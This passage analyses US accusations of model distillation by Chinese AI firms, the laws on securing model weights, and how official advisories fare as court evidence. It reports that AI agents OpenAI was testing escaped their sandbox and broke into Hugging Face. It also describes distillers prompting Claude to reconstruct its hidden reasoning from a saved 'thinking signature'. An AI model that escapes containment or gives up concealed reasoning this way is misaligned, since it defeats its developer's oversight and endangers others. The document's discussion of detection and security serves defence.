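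| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

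The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names OpenAI used. They probably refer to the small versions of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, though "GPT-4 Mini" could be GPT-4o mini from 2024.

The most charitable reading is that "V3" and "R1" mean families of models. DeepSeek kept both names for updated versions, as the table shows, and it could have trained those on answers from newer American models. The entry for MiniMax supports this reading. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but the original M2 came out in October 2025 and Google did not release Gemini 3 Pro until November. MiniMax could well have used it to improve M2.1, which followed in December.

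This reading accounts for the models but not the dates. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, well after the middle of the year. Anthropic is unlikely to have given DeepSeek early access to an unreleased model, since it doesn't accept the company as a customer. More likely, someone combined the dates from one report with the list of models from another, or added newer models and forgot to change the end date.

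A clerical error like this makes the list poor evidence about the original R1, the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini could have contributed to R1.

Moonshot's list has odder entries, including gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may download it, modify it and build commercial products with it, so training on its answers is not the breach of terms that the agencies complain about. Moonshot would also have had little to learn from it, since it has about 20 billion weights and Kimi K2 has a trillion. A developer might well use it for a routine task like sorting data, or for comparison in tests.

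The entry is also a clue to where the list came from. OpenAI does not sell access to gpt-oss-20b through its own API, so its customer records wouldn't show Moonshot using the model. An aggregator's records or Moonshot's own files might. If the list came from either source, it could include every American model that Moonshot's staff used for any purpose, rather than only those it distilled.

The list of models also seems to be unedited. It includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and "Nano Banana", a nickname for the same model. "Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking" is Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, well before the alleged campaign, so "GPT-3" may be a mistake for GPT-3.5 or for o3, a later reasoning model. CyberScoop counted 18 different models, but at least two of the entries are duplicates.

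The most prominent claim about Moonshot is that it took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kratsios had already made this accusation in July. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a new frontier model in about two weeks (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

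Xian's reply disposes of the idea that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable 5's answers. It doesn't rule out a late round of fine-tuning. A copier that collected a million exchanges in ten days would need

1,000,000 ÷ (10 × 86,400) ≈ 1.2 exchanges per second,

which is easy to spread over a thousand accounts, and a few days of further training could follow. The schedule is tight, and a company about to release its most important model might not want to disturb it. Still, it is possible. The agencies could have made their claim much stronger by saying how many exchanges they had in mind.

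### Who sent the requests

An American developer that finds a suspicious network of accounts still has to work out who is behind it. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has written an account in ChinaTalk that makes the transfer stations look more like an ordinary grey market than a secret tool of the AI companies. Chinese programmers who want Claude can't buy it directly, so they go to resellers, who usually charge about a tenth of the official price. The resellers advertise openly on the shopping site Taobao, the messaging app Telegram and the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*.

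Thousands of requests through one of these resellers may therefore come from thousands of unrelated people. A provider could easily mistake them for one coordinated campaign, especially because many programmers ask for similar things.

The resellers keep their prices low partly by using stolen credentials and by quietly substituting a cheaper model for the one the customer paid for. A Chinese company that ordered answers from Claude Opus may have received another model's answers, and its own records would then name the wrong model. Resellers also keep their customers' prompts and answers and sell them as training data. A Chinese laboratory that buys such a collection gets Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests. This is still distillation, and the laboratory presumably knows what it is buying. But the accounts that Anthropic sees belong to a reseller, and programmers with no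 part in the scheme wrote the prompts.

Staff at AI companies also use American models for ordinary work. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal programming. That may well have violated Anthropic's regional restrictions, but using a tool to write software is different from training a model on its answers. Chinese companies also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They could have done this for a distillation campaign, or to save money on subscriptions for everyday programming.

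None of this explains the prompts that ask a model to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. Of everything the agencies describe, these prompts are the hardest to reconcile with normal use. A programmer fixing a bug has little use for thousands of such reconstructions, but a developer could clearly use them to train a reasoning model. SecureWorld reports that the agencies attribute this tactic to DeepSeek in particular.

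### The Chinese replies

Within a day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called on the US to stop making unfounded accusations and attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's development. In April, it had called the accusation in NSTM-4 "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

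These are general denials. Stan (2026) observed in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that Mao did not dispute any allegation against a particular company, the account of how requests travelled or the claim about shared subscriptions. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Their silence proves little, because a company that fears a lawsuit or sanctions has good reason to keep quiet. Still, some points would be easy to answer. MiniMax could say whether it used Claude Code, and DeepSeek could point out that its alleged period of copying ended before Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed.

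The commerce ministry made the fullest argument. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the accusations groundless and "without legal basis" and said American companies had themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models. According to Chen and Li, the ministry had made the same charge in July.

The agencies object to distillation without permission. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to distil it, so an American start-up that trains on R1's answers has DeepSeek's permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict distillation. The comparison with American start-ups is therefore a fair reply only to someone who thinks distillation is wrong in itself.

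A better version of the double-standards argument concerns the American companies' own training data. CyberScoop noted that authors, artists and news organisations are suing several of them for training on copyrighted work without permission. A developer that believes it may learn from a novelist's books without asking is in an awkward position when somebody learns from its chatbot without asking. The developer can answer that the copier accepted a contract, while the developer never signed one with the novelist. This is a real legal difference, but most novelists would probably still see a double standard.

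On the "legal basis", the ministry is right if it means that the agencies identified no crime, but wrong if it means that they described no legal wrong, because breach of contract is one. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. That can't be the whole explanation, since a court can enforce a promise not to train on a model's answers without a statutory definition of distillation.

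People with no obvious duty to defend Beijing were also critical. Shen reported that when Kratsios accused Moonshot in July, several AI experts called the claims "political" and "reckless" on X. They objected that officials had offered no justification and that nobody owns a copyright in a model's output. The agencies' September lists supplied some specifics but did not address the copyright objection.

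The commerce ministry seemed more worried about further US action than about the advisory itself. Its spokesperson promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies, and in the same statement offered constructive talks. Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI later that month, which gave both governments a reason to keep a deal possible.

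### The three recommendations

The agencies recommend "three immediate actions" to American AI companies: detecting distillation, altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, and sharing intelligence with other companies. None of these is mandatory. Each has drawbacks, including for honest customers.

To detect copying, developers should look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would normally suggest, new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large enterprise. Copiers' accounts do look like this, but so do those of a start-up that has just moved its product to Claude, a university group testing models, or a programmer who wants full value from a flat monthly fee.

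Because distillers are rare among customers, even a good detector will accuse many innocent people. Suppose that a developer has 5 million accounts, of which distillers control 25,000, and that its detector catches 90 percent of distillers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

- distillers flagged: 25,000 × 0.90 = 22,500
- honest customers flagged: 4,975,000 × 0.01 = 49,750

About 69 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. If the developer reduced the error rate to 0.1 percent and the detector still caught as many distillers, the share of honest customers would fall to 18 percent, but the detector would probably catch fewer.

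The developer can check identities instead. ChinaTalk reported that in April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Honest users give up some privacy, and people without suitable documents may lose access, but Chinese customers can still buy access from the transfer stations.

**Altered responses.** The agencies advise developers to "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. According to SecureWorld, this can mean shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, or changes in style. Developers shouldn't tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew would switch to another route, but they should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators.

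How much this hurts an innocent customer depends on the method. An alternative correct proof does no harm, but a customer who gets shallower reasoning about a contract or a medical question has received a worse product than the one they paid for. The Next Web objected that every false positive is an ordinary customer with no way to know. On the invented figures above, that would be almost 50,000 people.

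The secrecy also works less well against the copiers it targets. The agencies report that copiers already run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures, so a Chinese laboratory may notice the change long before a small business does. A copier can also claim the exception for researchers by posing as one, while a real researcher who hasn't registered may publish test results for a model that the developer had secretly made worse.

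A developer would also take some legal risk, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, and advice from the NSA does not exempt them. Careful wording in the terms of use might reduce the risk, but announcing the practice would make all the developer's heavy users wonder about the answers they get. SecureWorld thinks the advisory has already had that effect.

The agencies want developers, cloud companies and API aggregators to compare what they see, because copiers spread their requests across services to avoid standing out on any one of them. This is a sensible response, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun a limited version of it before NSTM-4. SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not say who should organise the exchange or what legal protection participants would have.

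A business that loses its Claude account can normally go to OpenAI. But if Anthropic shares a mistaken suspicion with OpenAI, Google and the large cloud companies on the same day, the business may be shut out of all of them, with no common place to appeal. The precautions that reduce the antitrust risk, sharing only technical signs and having each company decide separately, would also limit this damage.

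Even developers that followed all three recommendations would miss some copying. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct attacks simple enough to stop, but the purchase of other people's conversations much harder to catch. The prompts in those conversations come from real users with real problems, so a detector would find little in them. If the developer altered the answers anyway, those users would get worse service.

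## Security guidance for developers and the laws that make it a duty

The September advisory's recommendations deal with customers who copy a model's answers. Official advice on protecting the weights is older, and the usual starting point is NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Private companies do not have to follow it, but California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws on how the largest developers protect their weights. The two American laws leave most of the details to the developers, which makes voluntary guidance more important.

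### What the agencies recommend

The 2024 guidance starts from the assumption that attackers will get into the network sooner or later. Its main advice on weights is to:

- limit access to a few privileged users, and require two people to act together, so that one bribed employee can't copy the file alone;
- keep the weights in a protected vault or a separate, highly restricted part of the network;
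- encrypt them in storage and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to hold keys so that nobody can simply copy them out;
- log what goes into and out of the system, set automatic alerts, and be ready to cut off a suspicious user or disconnect the whole system.

Encryption only partly protects model weights. A thief who copies an encrypted file without the key gets nothing useful. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so someone who controls that computer may be able to copy them from its memory.

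The agencies also recommend monitoring the network, and the size of a large model helps the defender. A model with a trillion weights, stored in a two-terabyte file, takes about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, sending it takes 18 days. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A patient thief can still send the file in small pieces, but the developer has more time to notice.

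The agencies rely on two-person control and monitoring, rather than background checks, to guard against insiders. This is a weakness because an employee with legitimate access doesn't need to break in.

The guidance also has the wrong audience for this purpose. NSA (2024) announced it as support for defence contractors and owners of national security systems who run models that somebody else developed. A contractor can lock away one finished model, but OpenAI's researchers change and test new models every day, and the company needs copies in several data centres. The agencies refer developers to separate international guidelines from 2023.

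The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, has published voluntary guidance that comes closer to what developers need. In July 2024 it advised them to keep model weights separate from training data and to consider encryption, approval by several people and machines with no network connection. Its January 2025 draft on the misuse of powerful models advises planning for the risk of theft before training one. Newer documents, also voluntary, are broader. The NSA, CISA and the FBI published guidance in May 2025 on protecting the data that AI systems use, and in December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft that fits AI into its general cybersecurity framework.

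### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The weights of Claude or GPT presumably count as unreleased because customers pay to use the models but never receive the weights themselves.

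The law requires a developer to follow the security measures it describes in its own framework, but it doesn't require two-person control or any other particular measure. Suppose a company reads the NSA's advice and writes in its framework that two employees must approve every transfer of weights. If a manager later lets one engineer move them alone, the company has broken the law, even if nobody stole anything. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

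This gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because it is harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate access controls" than a promise to require two signatures. The law limits this a little by requiring developers to explain how they incorporate national standards and industry best practices, so even a company that ignores NSA and NIST guidance has to write something on the subject. But a developer with modest security and an honest description of it probably complies.

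Distillation is outside this duty altogether, since a copier who buys answers never transfers any weights.

SB 53 also provides a more direct way for federal guidance to become binding. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal "guidance document" on incident reporting if its standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, but a developer that does so violates SB 53 if it doesn't meet the document's standards. Failing to follow federal guidance that has no legal force of its own could therefore lead to a California penalty, but only for incident reporting and only if the developer has opted in.

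SB 53's reporting rules are weak on theft. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury" or if the stolen model causes a catastrophe as the law defines it. If hackers stole Claude's weights but had not yet caused any harm with them, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to tell the state.

Legislators had considered a stricter rule. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the text of a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, listed theft of weights as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments weakened SB 53 by limiting some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million.

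Two other rules may help reveal a theft. SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation, including a developer's failure to keep a promise in its framework. Federal securities rules generally require listed companies, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The loss of a leading model's weights could easily be material, so investors might learn of it even if California's emergency office did not.

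### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a similar history. An earlier bill, published by the New York State Senate, counted a theft of weights as a safety incident if it gave evidence of increased risk, even if nobody was injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and in March 2026 she signed the amended version, which copies much of California's SB 53. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that large developers must address the protection of unreleased weights in a published framework. They also have only 72 hours to report an incident, less time than California allows. But under the amended definition, as under California's, a theft that hasn't injured anyone isn't an incident,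 so the deadline doesn't apply to it.

The main advantage of New York's act is that it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with broad power to write rules, which can add detail to the law. No California agency has that power under SB 53. The New York department has regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers for almost a decade. If it wrote similar rules for AI developers, the recommendations of the NSA or NIST would be an obvious starting point.

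The EU's rules are stricter on paper. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 explains how to meet this requirement. A company that signs the code must decide which attackers, including insiders, it intends to withstand and choose security measures to match. The suggested measures include background checks on people who could access the weights and a register of every device that stores them. Companies can substitute other equally effective measures.

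Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, but it still has to meet the act's requirement and show the Commission how it does so.

The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, expressly including the exfiltration of weights. Developers need not apply the security measures to a model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. This exception makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing something worse than a free model. However, whenever a Chinese company publishes a strong new model, the code may protect fewer American models.

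| Law | Enforceable from | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The Department of Financial Services oversees compliance, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2026, or 2 August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 | The European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

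In early December 2026, then, California and the Commission can act and New York can't. The penalties differ enormously. For Alphabet, with about $400 billion in annual revenue, 3 percent is $12 billion, while $1 million is less than it earns in two minutes,

$400 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes ≈ $760,000 per minute.

The American laws may not last. DWT considers both states prime targets for Trump's executive order, which tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order can't cancel a state law by itself; a court would have to strike the law down, or Congress would have to override it. If that happened in both states, the federal government would have removed two of the few binding rules that support its own advice on protecting weights.

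### Contracts and broken promises

For years, government contracts have turned security guidance into a duty. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 recommends controls for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. It isn't binding by itself, but the Pentagon's standard contract clause requires contractors to comply with it. A contractor that lies about its compliance and is paid can be sued under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses.

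In 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle such a case. It had reported a score of 104 on the Pentagon's scale, where 110 is perfect. A consultant it hired later put the score at minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct its report.

A similar case over model weights would need a contract that covers them. The existing clause protects the government's information, so it doesn't normally cover the weights of a commercial model the Pentagon uses. Congress began to fill this gap in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which ordered the Pentagon to develop security requirements for AI contractors and write them into its procurement rules.

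The law against deceptive practices applies even without a contract. In 2025 the FTC used it against GoDaddy, a web-hosting company that had advertised strong security but, according to the FTC, lacked basic safeguards. GoDaddy had to set up a security programme but paid no fine, which is normal for a first offence because the FTC can usually seek penalties only if the company then violates the order.

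Model weights pose a further difficulty, because a false promise is deceptive in this sense only if it matters to customers, and most people who use ChatGPT to write emails lose nothing when someone steals its weights. A bank that paid to train a model further on its own documents has a stronger complaint, because the stolen weights may contain traces of them. Investors have an even stronger one, but the precedent is discouraging. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds over a misleading security statement on its website. A judge let that part of the case proceed in 2024, but the commission dropped the whole case the next year.

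### The suit against OpenAI

No regulator appears to have penalised an AI developer for failing to protect its weights. The nearest case is California's suit against OpenAI, which concerns the testing of models rather than the protection of weights. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them.

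The complaint's title page cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53's reporting duty did not apply. It covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies, but SB 53 punishes that only if the policies were part of the published framework.

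A watchdog group has already made that argument against OpenAI, though again not about model weights. In February 2026, the group accused the company of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model in breach of its own safety commitments, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

The older law may also be more expensive for OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. At that rate, 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. But California courts can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic implants,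 at $1,250 per violation.

A company that advertised secure storage for its model weights but kept them on an ordinary server would be open to the same kind of claim. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This defence is reasonable when models misbehave in unexpected ways, but not when a company never installed the security it promised.

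### Duties for the victim

All of these rules bind the company that owns the weights. A hacker in Shanghai doesn't violate SB 53 or the RAISE Act by stealing them, and neither does a company that pays for the theft. Other laws apply to thieves, chiefly trade secret law, which protects the victim only if it took "reasonable measures" to keep the weights secret.

One argument for putting duties on developers is that they control the risk. They decide how many employees can copy a file and how fast data can leave a building, while the thief may be in a country that won't extradite anyone. Another is that developers suffer only part of the harm from a theft. A developer loses some of its lead over competitors, but if the thief removes the model's safeguards and uses it to attack hospitals, the harm falls on the hospitals and their patients. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore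 spend too little on security. In the findings of both state laws, legislators wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care".

Biology offers a precedent for making security a legal duty, and few people would say it blames laboratories for being robbed. American laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens such as anthrax must have a security plan, and everyone with access must pass a federal background check. If a sample goes missing, the laboratory must report it immediately, even if no one has fallen ill.

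The main objection to these laws is that they punish the victim of a theft. RAND, a research organisation, concluded in 2024 that no AI company could yet reliably withstand the most capable state hackers. A fine for failing to stop them would do little except add to the company's losses. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem. Being robbed is not itself a violation, so a developer that kept its promises owes no fine. The objection has more force against the EU's rule, under which the Commission could decide after a theft that the protection had not been "adequate".

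Fear of penalties also discourages companies from reporting thefts. A report gives the attorney general a reason to compare the developer's framework with what happened. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, but it doesn't stop the attorney general from using them. If California extended the reporting duty to every theft of weights, it could limit how the attorney general may use reports that companies file promptly, much as CISA 2015 restricts how regulators may use the threat information companies share.

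## How companies use official warnings in disputes, and what courts do with them

American developers accused Chinese companies of distillation before the White House did. The government probably relied in part on what the developers had told it, and Anthropic has since cited the government to support a new accusation. A judge weighing an official warning would want to know whether officials had checked the companies' claims or merely repeated them.

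### What the companies alleged

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News, OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reaching its models through outside routing services that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically. The select committee can hold hearings and publish reports but cannot send a bill to the House floor, so a letter to it is a way of getting attention.

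Anthropic followed on 23 February with the post that accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. It counted over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, over 3.4 million for Moonshot and over 150,000 for DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, which accounted for about 1 percent of the total. Anthropic identified the companies by comparing internet addresses, the technical details attached to requests, and the servers involved. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

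Anthropic asked for "rapid, coordinated action" by industry and policymakers. It also used the campaigns to defend export controls on chips, arguing that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Neither company could cite NSTM-4, which came two months later.

Anthropic did cite Kratsios's memorandum in its next accusation. In a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, the company accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Euronext. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the company told the senators the campaign came after the memorandum and defied the administration's warnings. Anthropic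 also noted the Pentagon's decision two days earlier to put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies.

The claim that Alibaba defied Kratsios is slightly wrong on the dates, because he signed NSTM-4 on 23 April, the day after the campaign began, although nearly all of the campaign came later. NSTM-4 also didn't order Alibaba to do anything. The memorandum was still useful to Anthropic, because it turned a complaint about customers who broke their contract into one about a foreign company that ignored the White House.

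Anthropic asked for clearer antitrust guidance, export controls on chips and penalties for companies that distil without permission. According to RANE (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report, the company also wanted Congress to limit China's access to American computing power. The letter had some effect before anyone tested its claims. Alibaba's American shares fell more than 3 percent, and Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Fortune (2026) that the accusation had given momentum to proposals for new export rules.

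The Chinese reply was partly mistaken. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report a complaint by the expert Tian Feng that Anthropic was using litigation to protect a monopoly, although Anthropic had only sent a letter. Tian used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

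### The September report

That accusation came in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report that describes distillation by seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
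| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Forwarded some customers' requests and extracted Claude's reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted Claude's reasoning and used Claude to clean and grade training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors |
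| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Ran a reseller of American models through a shell company |

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly served Claude to their own customers. Someone who asked Moonshot's Kimi a question would get Claude's answer and believe it came from Kimi. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers included an engineer at a Chinese state-owned enterprise, whose requests contained working passwords. If this is true, Moonshot wronged its own customers as well as Anthropic, and the customers' complaint may be easier to prove.

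Another allegation is that Moonshot and DeepSeek extracted reasoning that Anthropic had tried to hide. Instead of its full reasoning, Claude normally gives customers a "thinking signature", a reference that lets Anthropic's system find the reasoning again later in the same conversation. The two companies allegedly saved the signature, opened a new session, and persuaded Claude to convert it back into text. Extracting hidden reasoning looks more like taking something confidential than buying ordinary answers does, which matters in trade secret law.

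The counts cover unauthorised use of Claude for any purpose, and only part of that use supplied new answers for training. Alibaba also used Claude to build its research tools, and most of Zhipu's requests over one ten-day period were for cleaning up text it had already collected.

The figures for Alibaba also fit together awkwardly. If the June letter counted everything up to 5 June, then at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came in the following eight weeks:

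(151 million − 28.8 million) ÷ 56 days ≈ 2.2 million per day

The average in the letter was 640,000 exchanges per day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its use of Claude after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic had missed much of the earlier traffic. Both are plausible. Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges per day and says Alibaba switched to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. It also says Alibaba used the answers for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 models in February, so answers it collected between May and July can't have helped train those.

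In its discussion of distillation, Anthropic asked the government for nothing and mentioned neither NSTM-4 nor the September advisory.

### Whether the government's claims are independent

Before NSTM-4, witnesses in Congress relied on evidence from the companies. In written testimony for a House hearing on 16 April, Yusuf Mahmood said that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese firms of distillation, and cited the companies' own publications. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April, Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, likewise cited OpenAI's letter, a Google threat report and Anthropic's post in a footnote. Kratsios issued his memorandum the next day. By then Anthropic had been giving technical indicators to "relevant authorities" for at least two months, so the government very likely had some of the company's data.

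Seven weeks later, Anthropic cited the memorandum to the Senate. The testimony, the memorandum and the letter may all be based on the same account logs, in which case they are not three independent confirmations.

OpenAI and Anthropic are a better check on each other, because each can see only its own customers. Just Security treats their February disclosures as parts of one pattern, which is reasonable for DeepSeek, since both companies accused it. But their accounts are not fully independent. Anthropic said that other companies had corroborated some of its findings, and both companies gain if the US government punishes their Chinese competitors. When Anthropic wrote to the Senate in June, it was preparing to go public. Investors valued it at $965 billion, and cheap copies of Claude could lower that valuation.

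The September advisory has enough detail to compare with Anthropic's report. Five of the advisory's six companies also appear among Anthropic's seven, and in the case of Z.AI the accounts agree even on the model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the approximate date. But they differ on several points:

- The agencies accused StepFun, which Anthropic did not. Anthropic accused Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies did not.
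- The agencies dated Alibaba's copying to late 2025. Anthropic's accusations concern April to July 2026.
- The agencies said that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of that class, and the only attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up.

These differences are further evidence that the agencies had sources besides Anthropic, but they also mean that neither account confirms the other on the disputed points. The difference that most weakens Kratsios's account is that Anthropic's omits Moonshot's alleged copying of Fable, since Anthropic should know better than anyone who was using its best public model. His account could still be true, because Moonshot could have bought saved conversations from a reseller.

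### The warning as evidence

If Anthropic sued DeepSeek, or an American company that had resold Claude to it, and offered the September advisory as proof of the copying, the defendant would object that the advisory is hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party uses to prove that its contents are true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made the statement.

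Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) makes an exception for public records. In a civil case, a party may use an agency's "factual findings from a legally authorized investigation" unless the opponent shows that the source or the circumstances "indicate a lack of trustworthiness". In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), a case about the crash of a Navy training plane, the Supreme Court held that these findings can include an investigator's conclusions, so the manufacturer could use a Navy report that blamed pilot error.

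NSTM-4 would probably fail the first part of the rule because Kratsios described no investigation and his office is advisory. The advisory has a better chance because the FBI has clear authority to investigate and the agencies made specific allegations about specific companies.

The defendant would then have to show that the advisory is untrustworthy. Judges commonly consider how promptly the officials investigated, how expert they were, whether they held a hearing, and whether they had a motive to reach a particular answer. The NSA and the FBI would do well on expertise but badly on the hearing, since nothing suggests that the accused companies had a chance to answer before publication. There is also a possible motive, because the administration openly wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. DeepSeek's lawyers would also point out that the entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't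 fit the agencies' own dates.

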